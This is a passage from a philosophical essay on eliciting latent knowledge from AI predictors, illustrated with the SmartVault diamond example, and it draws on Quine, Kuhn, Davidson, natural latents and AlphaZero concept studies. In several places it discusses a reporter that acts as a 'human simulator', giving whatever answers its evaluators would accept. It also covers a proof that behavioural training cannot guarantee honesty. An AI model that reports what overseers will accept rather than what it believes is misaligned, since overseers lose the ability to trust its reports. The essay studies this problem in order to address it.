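People can learn from someone with a different ontology whether Kuhn or Norton is right. They can usually keep using the old words if Norton is right, but may have to learn some new ones if Kuhn is. If Kuhn is right, a reporter that understood both the predictor and English might still have no English sentence for some of the predictor's states, and it would have to teach the owner something before it could answer questions about them.

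That is less likely to happen with the question about the diamond. Kuhn says that "gold" is easy to translate, because it names a widespread, useful and easily recognised substance, and people have applied the word to the same samples for centuries. "Diamond" seems to be a similar word. "Water" is harder to translate. Chemists in 1750 thought that water was essentially a liquid, so "H₂O", which also covers ice and steam, isn't an exact translation of their word. Nobody who asked for a glass of water in 1750 would have suspected that the word needed clarifying.

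### The jade is still there

The word "jade" also seemed unproblematic until 1863, when chemists discovered that people had been using it for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that in 1763 somebody has a lump of jade in a SmartVault. The lump is jadeite, and jadeite is what the owner really has reason to care about, although he has never heard of it and couldn't tell it from nephrite.

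The predictor distinguishes jadeite from nephrite, and it predicts that a certain plan will turn the jadeite into nephrite. The owner asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, and the reporter answers "yes". This answer is true, because "jade" covers nephrite as well, and it translates the prediction as honestly as the owner's vocabulary allows. But it omits the change to nephrite, which is what the owner would most want to know about.

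The answer about jade is true, unlike a sentence using Newton's "mass", which may be neither true nor false. We still use the word "jade" for both minerals. Asking only unambiguous questions, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, would not have helped the owner, because this question would have seemed unambiguous in 1763.

One proposal is to have the reporter warn people when an answer depends on distinctions they haven't yet made. Before answering, the reporter checks whether the answer would be true under each of various ways people might later refine their concepts. If the results mostly agree, it answers without a warning. If they vary a lot, it gives the answer that is correct in people's present vocabulary and adds that this answer leaves out something they don't yet have the concepts to understand.

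For example, the reporter might consider three things that could happen to the word "jade":

| How people might refine "jade" | Will there be jade in the vault? | Will there be a stone in the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| It continues to cover both minerals | Yes | Yes |
| It comes to mean only jadeite | No | Yes |
| It comes to mean only nephrite | Yes | Yes |

If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the answers about jade are 1, 0 and 1. Their variance, which measures how much they disagree, is 2/9, not far below the maximum of 1/4. The variance of the answers about a stone is zero. So the reporter would tell the owner without a warning that there will be a stone in the vault, but would attach a warning to its answer about jade. It could also give more weight to the refinements that people are more likely to make.

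If the reporter skips the warning and answers in the improved vocabulary straight away, the owner may misunderstand it. Imagine people who don't distinguish moonshine from water, and who keep a bottle of moonshine labelled "water" in their vault. A robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. If the owners ask whether there is still a bottle of water in the vault, a reporter that uses our more refined concept will answer "yes". That is true in our English, but in theirs it suggests that nobody has touched the moonshine.

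### Which distinctions matter

The proposal's harder problem is deciding which refinements the reporter should consider, because any concept can be refined in endless ways. Someone might decide to use "jade" only for stones with an even number of atoms. If the reporter had to consider that refinement, almost every answer about jade would need a warning, and the owner would learn almost nothing from the warnings.

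The reporter would have to know something about what people care about to leave out the silly refinements. Suppose a robot surgeon can save a dog's life by turning its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could see nothing wrong, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. If the robot did the same thing to the diamond, its owner probably wouldn't mind. We can't tell from the geometry alone that one change needs a warning and the other doesn't.

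This makes the proposal harder to carry out, but it doesn't make the owner's question meaningless. A mineralogist sent back to 1763 would have the same problem, because she would know thousands of things about the stone that its owner didn't and would have to guess which of them he would want to hear. She would probably tell him that it was about to become a different mineral, but not how many atoms it contained. People rely on experts for this kind of judgement all the time without concluding that there is no right answer about what the experts know.

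As the predictor gets better, though, more of its plans may come with warnings. If the owner ignores the warnings, he is no longer overseeing the system. If he rejects every plan with a warning, he may be left with only plans that human experts could have thought of. Rejecting them all might still be reasonable when the vault contains a stone, because there are usually plans that leave the stone alone, and the owner can choose one without knowing what jadeite is. It would be less reasonable in medicine, where the best treatment might depend on something that no doctor yet understands.

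### Newton's position and ours

The trouble arose in both cases because one word covered two things: "mass" covered two quantities that were almost equal wherever anyone had measured them, and "jade" covered two minerals that nobody could tell apart. This is why the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's claim as less sweeping than those of Putnam and Kripke. Their arguments would apply to "Moon" as much as to "mass", but Field's gives no reason to worry about "Moon". Papineau (1996) similarly holds that the definitions of scientific terms are always imprecise, but that this usually does no harm. In his view, the imprecision leaves open what a term refers to only in special cases, and then scientists need to refine the definition.

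So a large difference in ontology can produce real indeterminacy in some cases without producing it in all of them. We can also identify those cases. The indeterminacy matters for Newton's word "mass" at high speeds, and for "jade" when somebody cares which mineral they have.

Nobody could describe what was indeterminate about "mass" before Einstein's theory. In 1700 nobody could have known that the word had two readings. The predictor may know more than the owner of the SmartVault, as we know more than Newton. If one of the owner's words covers two things that the predictor distinguishes, he can't find this out by thinking harder about the word. Either the reporter has to tell him, or somebody has to find the distinction inside the network.

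There are some reasons to think a machine's ontology could differ from ours in the way Einstein's differed from Newton's. Kuhn says a vocabulary would work the same way however someone acquired it, even if it came from their genes or a skilled neurosurgeon, so learning by gradient descent shouldn't disqualify a machine. He also thinks people can share a concept without recognising its instances in the same way, just as two maps with different grids can give different coordinates for Chicago and still put it in the same place. The predictor might therefore share a jeweller's concept of a diamond even if it recognises diamonds by some pattern of light that no jeweller has noticed.

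People who disagree about physics still have a great deal in common. Kuhn points out that before students can learn what Newton meant by "force", they need words for physical objects and their locations in space and time. Teachers then use these words to describe the examples from which students learn the rest. A follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein can both point at the Moon, and the owner in 1763 and the mineralogist can both pick up the stone. If the predictor also tracks objects and their positions, people could probably learn its stranger concepts in the same way. If it doesn't, the examples of mass and jade are much less reassuring, because in both of them people could at least agree on which thing they were talking about.

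## A predictor that does not represent the world in human objects

Unlike the SmartVault's owner, the predictor may not represent the world even in terms of ordinary objects. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a sequel to the original report, contrasts two predictors that could both forecast the video correctly. One treats objects, such as a diamond, as basic and assumes that their properties stay the same over time. The other has only a detailed model of physics, in which the steady picture of a diamond is a complicated consequence of light bouncing off a stable pattern of atoms.

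Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that works at a higher level than people do, forecasting what a society will do from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy predictor, whose workings people might not recognise as abstractions at all. It might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations. They consider the pure physics model unlikely, and expect it would be comparatively easy to translate if it did occur. They also find it plausible that AI systems will think mostly in familiar concepts, but don't want to rely on that.

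A sceptic about AI can use a predictor like this to resist the comparison with the cleaner. She can argue that Quine's rival translations do no harm between people because people have so much else in common, and that the predictor shares none of it with us.

### What people have in common

The cleaner and the court have similar bodies. Their eyes respond to the same range of light, and their brains divide a scene into solid things that continue to exist when nobody is looking. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and infer that a baby must have done nearly all the work of narrowing down its possible meanings before hearing it. A child who hears "rabbit" doesn't have to rule out rabbit stages, because she was never inclined to take the word that way.

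People also share many interests. A thief and an owner disagree about who should have the diamond, but both want the whole stone and would notice if half were missing. The predictor's training rewards accurate video, so predicting the diamond correctly earns no more reward than predicting an equally large patch of wall correctly.

People learn words together, in front of the things the words are about, which Davidson called triangulation. A mother and her child both turn towards a dog, and each notices the other turning. Many things cause the child to say "dog", including the pattern of light on her retina and the breeder who sold the animal. The causes of the child's response and her mother's meet at the dog, much as a surveyor's lines of sight from two places meet at a distant tower. The predictor learned from recordings, without anyone looking at the diamond with it.

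Finally, people correct each other. If a court interpreter mistranslates the cleaner, she can say, "No, I meant the pedestal." Kripke's community of speakers relies on such corrections too. When developers train a reporter, however, only the human teacher corrects it. The predictor gives no signal when the reporter mistranslates one of its states, and its forecasts stay the same however bad the translation is.

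These differences are real, and together they make a good case for treating the cleaner and the predictor differently. But the sceptic also has to explain how the features they share bear on the human case.

### A dilemma

Suppose that facts about people's bodies and lives fix what their words mean, so that the cleaner's word "diamond" is about diamonds because of her eyes, needs, upbringing and conversations. Then Quine was wrong to say that rival translations remain even given all the physical facts, because these are physical facts. Kripke's sceptic was also wrong, because he offered to consider any fact at all, and these facts fix meaning. The general argument for scepticism therefore fails, so nobody can use it against the predictor.

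The sceptic may still doubt that the predictor's states have settled meanings, but her doubt is now only about whether this machine has enough of the features that fix meaning, and that may differ between machines. A robot that learned words by handling stones alongside a jeweller would have more of these features than the SmartVault's predictor. If the missing features matter, developers might be able to add some.

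There are some grounds for thinking that the shared features don't fix meaning. Eyes respond in the same way to a rabbit and to its stages, and anyone who wants to eat a rabbit wants its parts. A mother and child who look at a dog together are also looking at a stage of the dog. If the mother corrects the child, a rival translation manual can reinterpret her words. But if the shared features don't fix meaning, nothing settles what the cleaner's words mean either, and the sceptic has to explain how the court learned anything from her.

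She might take a middle position, that the shared features leave people with several translations that agree about everything a court would ask, while translations of the predictor's states disagree about where the diamond is. She may well be right about people. But the example of rabbits and rabbit stages doesn't support her claim about the predictor, because those translations agree about where the rabbits are, so she would need evidence about the predictor itself.

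Some features on the list may not matter. Someone who has been blind from birth can learn the word "diamond" from touch and conversation, and a court can believe her testimony that she felt inside a box and found it empty. A witness who has no interest in jewels can still report that one is missing. These examples show that we can't judge whether a difference matters just from how large it is, though they don't show that a speaker could lack all the shared features at once, since a blind witness still has a human brain and has grown up among people.

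### Likeness to the interpreter

A bolder reply is that meaning consists in being like whoever is doing the interpreting. On this view, to say that the cleaner believes the diamond is gone is to say that she is in the sort of state that would lead *us* to say, "The diamond is gone." We can say this about the cleaner because she is like us, but we can't say it about the predictor, because we aren't like a tangle of correlations. The view also explains why we hesitate to say what a spider believes, so it isn't merely a device for excluding machines.

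This reply applies the same rules to people and machines but reaches different verdicts about them. However, it is a theory of what makes a translation correct. Anyone who accepts it thinks that some translations of the cleaner's words are right and others wrong, and has therefore given up the general scepticism. The remaining disagreement is about how much likeness is needed, and in what respects.

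The physics predictor and the owner store information about the vault in very different forms. But the predictor might have a state that arises when the diamond leaves the vault and leads it to forecast what would follow, such as a jeweller's dismay when he examines the fake on camera. The owner's belief that the diamond is gone has the same kind of cause and effect. The sceptic would have to explain why the difference in form matters more than this similarity. If she insists on likeness in every respect, she will also have to deny that a dog knows where it buried its bone.

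Likeness also comes in degrees. "The dog believes its bone is under the oak" isn't an exact translation of anything in the dog's head, since the dog knows nothing about oaks, but we can use it to predict where the dog will dig. As a mind becomes less like ours, we might expect our sentences to fit it less well. The view gives no reason to expect a point at which every question about that mind suddenly has no answer.

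The oddest consequence is that the meaning of the predictor's states would depend on who interprets them. A second predictor with the same design would closely resemble the first, so a state could mean that the diamond is gone when the second predictor interprets it, but mean nothing when the owner does. This needn't trouble the owner, because he wants to know whether the forecast took a theft into account, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks.

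### Sixteen million reporters

The differences between people and the predictor affect how much we can conclude from the same evidence. Suppose ten features, each present or absent, describe everything the predictor has worked out about the vault. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A reporter for the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" assigns "yes" or "no" to each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible reporters.

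Suppose also that people can label 1,000 of the states with complete confidence. Each label rules out half of the remaining reporters, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 reporters still fit after all 1,000 labels. They differ only about the other 24 states, in which nobody can tell what happened. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond in all 24, the direct translator answers "no" every time and the human simulator answers "yes". The other 16,777,214 reporters give some mixture of the two answers.

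The count would be the same for the cleaner, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the speaker is a person. If ten features of a scene could affect whether she says "The diamond is there", and we had heard what she says in 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, then 16,777,216 ways of filling in the other 24 would fit what we had heard.

The difference is how confidently we can favour one candidate in advance. The remaining reporters all fit the labels perfectly, so we can't use the labels to choose between them. If we start by thinking them all equally likely, each has about a one in 17 million chance of being correct. To be 50% confident in one of them, we would need to have considered it about 17 million times as likely as each of the others before seeing any labels.

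When the cleaner says "diamond", we assume without noticing that she means what we mean. She grew up speaking English, and we have never met anybody who uses the word differently. We know much less about how a predictor is likely to generalise to new cases. We could favour simple reporters, but Christiano and colleagues argued that the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator when the predictor is large enough.

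Finding the right reporter is therefore harder than understanding the cleaner. But the example doesn't rule out a right reporter, since it assumes that in each of the 24 unlabelled states the diamond is either in the vault or not. The problem is underdetermination, and other evidence could reduce it. In one respect the machine is easier to study than the cleaner, because developers can read and alter nearly every step of its calculations.

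Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a similar problem arises even when there is nothing to translate. They use a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, to represent an agent's surroundings, its decisions and the score that its training rewards.

In the main example, an AI system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The system may be able to infer the answer, because sunshine affects the measurements. But its developers can't check the answer against the sunshine itself, so the answer's score can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

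Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept. In their set-up, every variable has its own name and each question names a variable, so the agent and its developers use the same vocabulary. The theorem would therefore hold even for a machine that shared our ontology completely.

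They also give an example in which a person and a machine learn different things from the same data. A drone sends its operator everything from its camera and its lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The operator can't interpret the clouds of lidar points, but the drone can use them to work out the shapes of the objects around it. She might need the drone's help to know what is there, but she and the drone needn't disagree about what kinds of things there are.

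The theorem's lesson seems to apply to people too. A school that rewards pupils only for answers their teachers mark as correct can't be certain of producing honest pupils, because some may learn to write whatever the teachers will accept. But certainty is a high standard, and courts rely on witnesses without being certain that they are honest.

### From the predictor's variables to ours

Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in the human's picture of the world to be a function of the predictor's variables. Once we fix everything in the predictor's picture, the human's variable can take only one value. They admit in a footnote that they can't say precisely why we should expect such functions to exist, but they offer a reason for hope. The human and the predictor both make good predictions, so each of their pictures must correspond to reality in some way that explains its success.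 A translator can go from the predictor's picture to reality, and from reality to the human's picture.

Let f be the first step and g the second. If the predictor is in state p, then f(p) is the world as the predictor represents it, and g(f(p)) is the value of the human's variable. For this to give the right answer every time, the predictor's state must differ whenever the human's variable does. If the predictor is in the same state whether there is a diamond or a perfect fake on the pedestal, no function of that state can give the right answer in both cases.

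If the predictor can't tell diamonds from glass, it is ignorant in the same way as a cleaner who can't tell them apart. An honest report from either would be that the object might be diamond or glass. We shouldn't conclude that the predictor knows where the diamond is but that this knowledge has no correct translation.

A strange ontology can therefore make the function very complicated without preventing it from existing. The physics predictor has no variable for the number of people in a room. But if it has computed where all the atoms are, their positions determine that number, because it can't change unless some of the atoms move.

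Quine and Putnam would ask whether there is only one correct f. But if one of Putnam's rearrangements applies equally to the predictor's states and the owner's words, the reporter's answers don't change. The sceptic can change them only by treating the two differently, for example by rearranging what the predictor's states represent but not what the owner's words refer to. She could do the same to the cleaner and the court, so that testimony about a diamond would be interpreted as testimony about cherries. To do this only to the predictor, she needs a reason that Putnam's argument doesn't supply.

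Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the best predictive model contains none of our familiar variables. They compare this to a case in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program. We might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover its rules ourselves. But once we could watch it run, we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to tables and people, and the right match might "click into place".

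They aren't satisfied with this, because they want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model. Their caution seems wise, because when translation is complicated enough, a reporter can invent the structure its evaluators hope to find, and people might feel that an invented match was right too.

### Whether it is the same chair

Choosing questions carefully can make a mismatch less troublesome. Christiano and colleagues ask only plain, unambiguous questions, a restriction they call narrow elicitation. They set aside borderline cases and don't ask the machine to explain new concepts. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

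Their examples show how a machine that doesn't represent the world in terms of our objects could still answer questions about them. An AI system might represent the world as constantly changing fields. Someone could ask it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in its representation stays the same from one minute to the next, but Christiano and colleagues think it ought to answer "yes". For the person asking, the chair he sees at 7:06 looks just like the one he saw at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

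If somebody secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, that explanation would be false. The chair would look the same because the replacement was a good match. They don't much mind what the system says about the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose parts have been replaced over many years, as long as it can distinguish between the different reasons why the ship might look the same.

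The approach can work even with a mistaken human theory. Suppose the system models flu as caused by viruses, but its questioners blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist poisoned them instead, it should answer that miasma wasn't the cause. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and wouldn't use a question about miasma to show that a method had failed.

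In these cases, the answer depends on what caused what, which the machine can track without having a category for chairs or miasma. The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, goes further by trying to protect the diamond without translating the word "diamond". Developers start with cases in which a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that picture. When the predictor forecasts the same picture for a new plan, they check whether the explanation still applies.

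For the physics predictor, the explanation might be that the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off atoms in a stable arrangement. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture still looks the same, but the atoms have not stayed in a stable arrangement. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Normally the arrangement lasts because small disturbances can't break it up. The swap is a very large disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because the robber made sure they did.

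When the Alignment Research Center set out this plan, it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. The plan also still depends partly on what people mean. If the owner takes the diamond out, dusts it and puts it back, that is a large disturbance too, and the diamond looks the same afterwards because he replaced it carefully. Somebody has to decide that dusting is normal and theft isn't, which requires some knowledge of what the owner cares about. But this may be much easier than translating everything in the predictor.

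### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about when one mind's variables must be functions of another's. They introduce it as a response to the problem Quine made famous, that models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. They treat the cases of people from different cultures, people and AI systems, and successive scientific theories in the same way.

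Alice and Bob each have a model of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Both models assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed, but each explains the observations with its own hidden variable, which Wentworth and Lorell call a latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. If we roll a biased die many times, its bias mediates between the rolls, because once we know the bias, one roll tells us nothing about the next.
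- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense, because we can read it off any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, if X₁ and X₂ describe the particles in two separate regions of a gas, the gas's temperature is a natural latent. Both regions have the same temperature, so we can work it out from the particles in either. Once we know the temperature, the particles in one region give no further information about those in the other.

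The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common. Bob's latent has to account for everything they have in common, because otherwise X₁ would still help predict X₂ once Bob's latent was known. Bob's latent must therefore determine Alice's, which is why a natural latent is enough.

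Nothing weaker than the redundancy condition is enough, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Mediation would hold, since once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ to be a function of Bob's. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂.

This is a problem for the view that translation requires a shared biology. If Alice is the owner and Bob is the predictor, the naturalness condition applies only to Alice's variable. Bob can represent the world in any way, provided that his variables fully account for how the observations are connected. For example, he might track every particle in one region of the gas and have no variable for temperature, but the temperature would still be a function of his variables.

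Alice can't learn from the theorem which function it is. The theorem also doesn't settle whether to translate in terms of rabbits or rabbit stages. Any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they contain the same information, but "where the rabbits are" and "where the rabbit stages are" also contain the same information. The theorem is more useful against a rival translation that differs on whether there is a rabbit at all.

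Applying it to the SmartVault produces a disappointing result. Suppose the vault has a north camera and a south camera, and X₁ and X₂ are what they show:

| On the pedestal | North camera | South camera | The owner's variable | A variable the predictor could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Diamond | Diamond | In the vault | Looks present |
| A perfect fake | Diamond | Diamond | Gone | Looks present |
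| Nothing | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Gone | Looks absent |

If fakes were impossible, the owner's variable would be natural, since either camera would reveal it and the other would add nothing. But when fakes are possible, neither camera reveals whether the diamond is there. The predictor could explain the connection between the cameras with a variable that has the same value for the diamond and the fake, and the owner's variable isn't a function of that variable. The natural latent here is whether the diamond *looks* present, which a human simulator already reports.

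The theorem also has an approximate version. If Alice's latent is nearly natural, then on average Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about it. But that average can be low even when the remaining uncertainty is about the cases that matter. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases the diamond is on the pedestal in 900, nothing is there in 99, and a perfect fake is there in one. The owner starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Seeing the picture from one camera reduces this to about 0.011 bits on average, all of which comes from the possibility of a fake.

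The owner could get a better guarantee by having a jeweller test two corners of the stone, since each test would show whether it was diamond. Whether the stone is a diamond would then be much closer to a natural latent over the two tests. But the theorem also requires the owner and the predictor to agree about the probabilities of the results and about how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. The predictor in the original example forecasts only what the camera records, so it may have no expectations about a jeweller's tests.

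The court would have the same difficulty with a witness who relied on her eyes. If the cleaner had testified that the diamond was still there at noon, but a good enough fake could have fooled her, the court would also have needed a jeweller.

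## Machine concepts that no human sentence expresses

Quine held that there is always more than one correct translation. A sceptic who has given up on his argument for this can still object that some of the predictor's states have no correct translation.

A content is inexpressible if no English sentence translates it, and indeterminate if several translate it equally well. On Field's view, Newton's word "mass" has two good translations into modern physics. Kuhn thinks that some of Newton's statements have none, though we can learn to understand them.

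Quine's argument doesn't support the claim that no human sentence expresses some machine concepts. His linguist can always find a translation, and her only problem is that a colleague could choose a different one. So the sceptic needs a new argument, and we can't assume that it would prove too much just because Quine's did.

A very foreign ontology could make contents indeterminate or inexpressible, depending on how exact a translation has to be. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that Russian speakers have to distinguish lighter blue, *goluboy*, from darker blue, *siniy*. If translating "The car is blue" into Russian requires an exact one-word match, "blue" has no translation. If the nearest match will do, it has two, and the English sentence gives no reason to choose one over the other. But if we allow a phrase, "light blue or dark blue" is exactly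 right.

The predictor might similarly sort the things on the pedestal into kinds that cut across ours. No English noun would exactly match such a kind, but several rough descriptions might fit it equally well. To show that no human sentence can express the predictor's content, the sceptic would have to rule out every phrase, however long, not just every word.

### Davidson's argument and Nagel's reply

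Donald Davidson thought that nobody could make sense of a completely untranslatable way of thinking. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that we have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation. Because we can translate "Schnee ist weiß", we know that it is true if and only if snow is white. Saying that some creatures have a system of concepts we can't translate would naturally mean that most of what they say is true but we can't put it into our language. Without a translation, though, we learn nothing from hearing that their sentences are mostly true. So any evidence that we could never interpret their noises would be equally good evidence that the noises weren't speech.

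Davidson used the principle of charity, the interpreter's assumption that speakers are mostly right, against milder versions of the idea. In his example, a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has a good view, he probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can compare these explanations only because you and he agree about boats, masts and much else. Davidson concluded that when we can interpret most of what people say, no evidence forces us to attribute the remaining differences to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

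Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining minds more limited than ours. Some people's understanding never develops beyond that of a nine-year-old, and they can't learn what Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem mean. Suppose everyone were like this, and one of them thought there might be truths none of them could ever grasp. If Davidson were right, this thought would make no sense, but it would be true. Nagel saw no reason why other minds couldn't surpass ours in the same way.

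This seems to refute the claim that our language can express every content, but it doesn't show that all of a mind's contents could be inexpressible in it. Nagel's nine-year-olds could tell that a physicist was speaking rather than making meaningless sounds, because they would understand her when she asked for lunch.

The predictor doesn't talk, so we can't judge it this way. But if it forecasts the video correctly in thousands of new cases, some of its states must carry information about the room, whether or not we can translate them. That is a reason to think those states have content, and it gives translators somewhere to start.

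Davidson also imagined a Saturnian, whose language we think we understand, telling us that he is translating from Plutonian, which we can't translate at all. Davidson said we would start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. The SmartVault's owner would have a similar worry if a reporter's answer was that the predictor had reached a conclusion no English sentence could express, because he couldn't easily tell an honest report from a mistranslation or an evasion.

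### The data-mining system and the pet rock

Cappelen and Dever think that AI systems could have contents we lack, which they call alien. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some instances: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may just be a disease that nobody has named, or it may not fit categories such as "disease" or "violence", in which case we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

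We would at least know that the system was sorting things by whether they had the factor, as we do with our own predicates. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that is free to redesign its maps. It might combine space, time and politics in one arrangement and use symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. Eventually we might not recognise the results as maps.

A follower of Quine and Davidson could object that an interpreter can always produce *some* translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that the interpreter may recognise that a system classifies things intelligently and still find that none of our categories groups them in the same way. They add that the interpreter's method may not apply at all, because it requires the system to have beliefs and desires, or something like them, and the system may have none. The first reply is better, because if a system has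 nothing like beliefs, we may doubt whether it has any content that a translation could fail to capture.

Cappelen and Dever think that a machine's states could also get their content in a different way from our words, which they call an alien metasemantics. They use the example of a pet rock to show that this must have limits. Alex claims that the rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that those are the human ways of meaning something, that rocks do it with quartz crystals, and that this rock has a cluster of them on its upper left.

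Cappelen and Dever compare meaning with a recession to explain what is wrong with Alex's answer. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so creatures without banks or jobs could have one if their bartering changed in the right way, but not by all needing haircuts. Similarly, whatever gives a state its content must be able to play the role of content. If content consists in truth conditions, whatever provides it must help to explain why the state is correct in some situations and not in others. The crystals can't do this, because they stay in the same place whatever the weather.

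A harder case is an AI system that helps to guide the economy. Suppose its outputs are said to represent probability distributions over sets of strategies for playing certain games, because of the games it simulates and the way stock markets react to it. Cappelen and Dever defend calling these distributions contents by asking what we use contents for. One use is to assess whether people act and change their minds rationally. We assess the economic system by how well it guides the economy and how well it prepares itself to do so, and these strange contents may make the best sense of it by that standard.

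Cappelen and Dever allow that even this likeness of purpose could fail. We could then look for more and more general likenesses, but each step makes it harder to say how the machine differs from the rock. The sceptic has no reason to say that the predictor's states have content unless they do some of what our own contents do, and if they do, we can use that likeness to begin describing them.

Cappelen and Dever describe the systems they have in mind as "fundamentally different, but not alien". These systems may lack the appetites and fears that lions have, but they contain neural networks, and people built them to draw distinctions that people care about, such as between malignant and benign tumours. This description is reasonable for a system that learned from human labels, but less reassuring for a network that learned without them.

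### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with an alien content. One is bridging, or finding a content of our own that corresponds to it. The two contents may be similar, or one may be part of the other, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. They may also correspond without sharing anything. For example, "I am in pain" makes a statement, while "ouch" only expresses pain. Neither translates the other, but someone who treats "ouch" as if it were "I am in pain" will seldom go wrong.

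The owner of the SmartVault may need only a partial translation of the predictor's state. That state might contain far more than "The diamond is gone", but if it contains at least that, the reporter can give him the part he asked for.

The other remedy is integration, in which we acquire the new content ourselves. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light when it detects its factor. We could coin the word "gloobish" and define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but we would learn nothing new from it. Someone who knows no Greek could also define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would understand Homer no better. For integration, "gloobish" has to mean the feature itself.

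People often acquire words by deferring to experts. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to a machine, because deferring may involve respecting someone for what they know. But we can also learn a concept from examples, as students learn "mass" in Kuhn's account. Researchers have tried to teach people a machine's chess concepts this way.

### Four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

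AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They assumed that they could represent a concept as a vector v, and that v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, where z is the list of the network's activations for that position. (To calculate v · z, we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results.) They then looked for the v whose entries had the smallest total size and which satisfied this condition at every step t:

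v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) from a worse one. Roughly, v represents something that the better plan always has at least as much of as the worse one. To find things that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the total size of v's entries small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information. This method doesn't require anyone to specify the concept in advance.

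Many vectors found in this way would be useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the finished version's in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with what it achieved after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

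They also checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. If they couldn't, they rejected the concept as not new, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each of them attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

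| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The study covered 13 concepts. The players did better on eight of them after studying, the same on three and worse on two.

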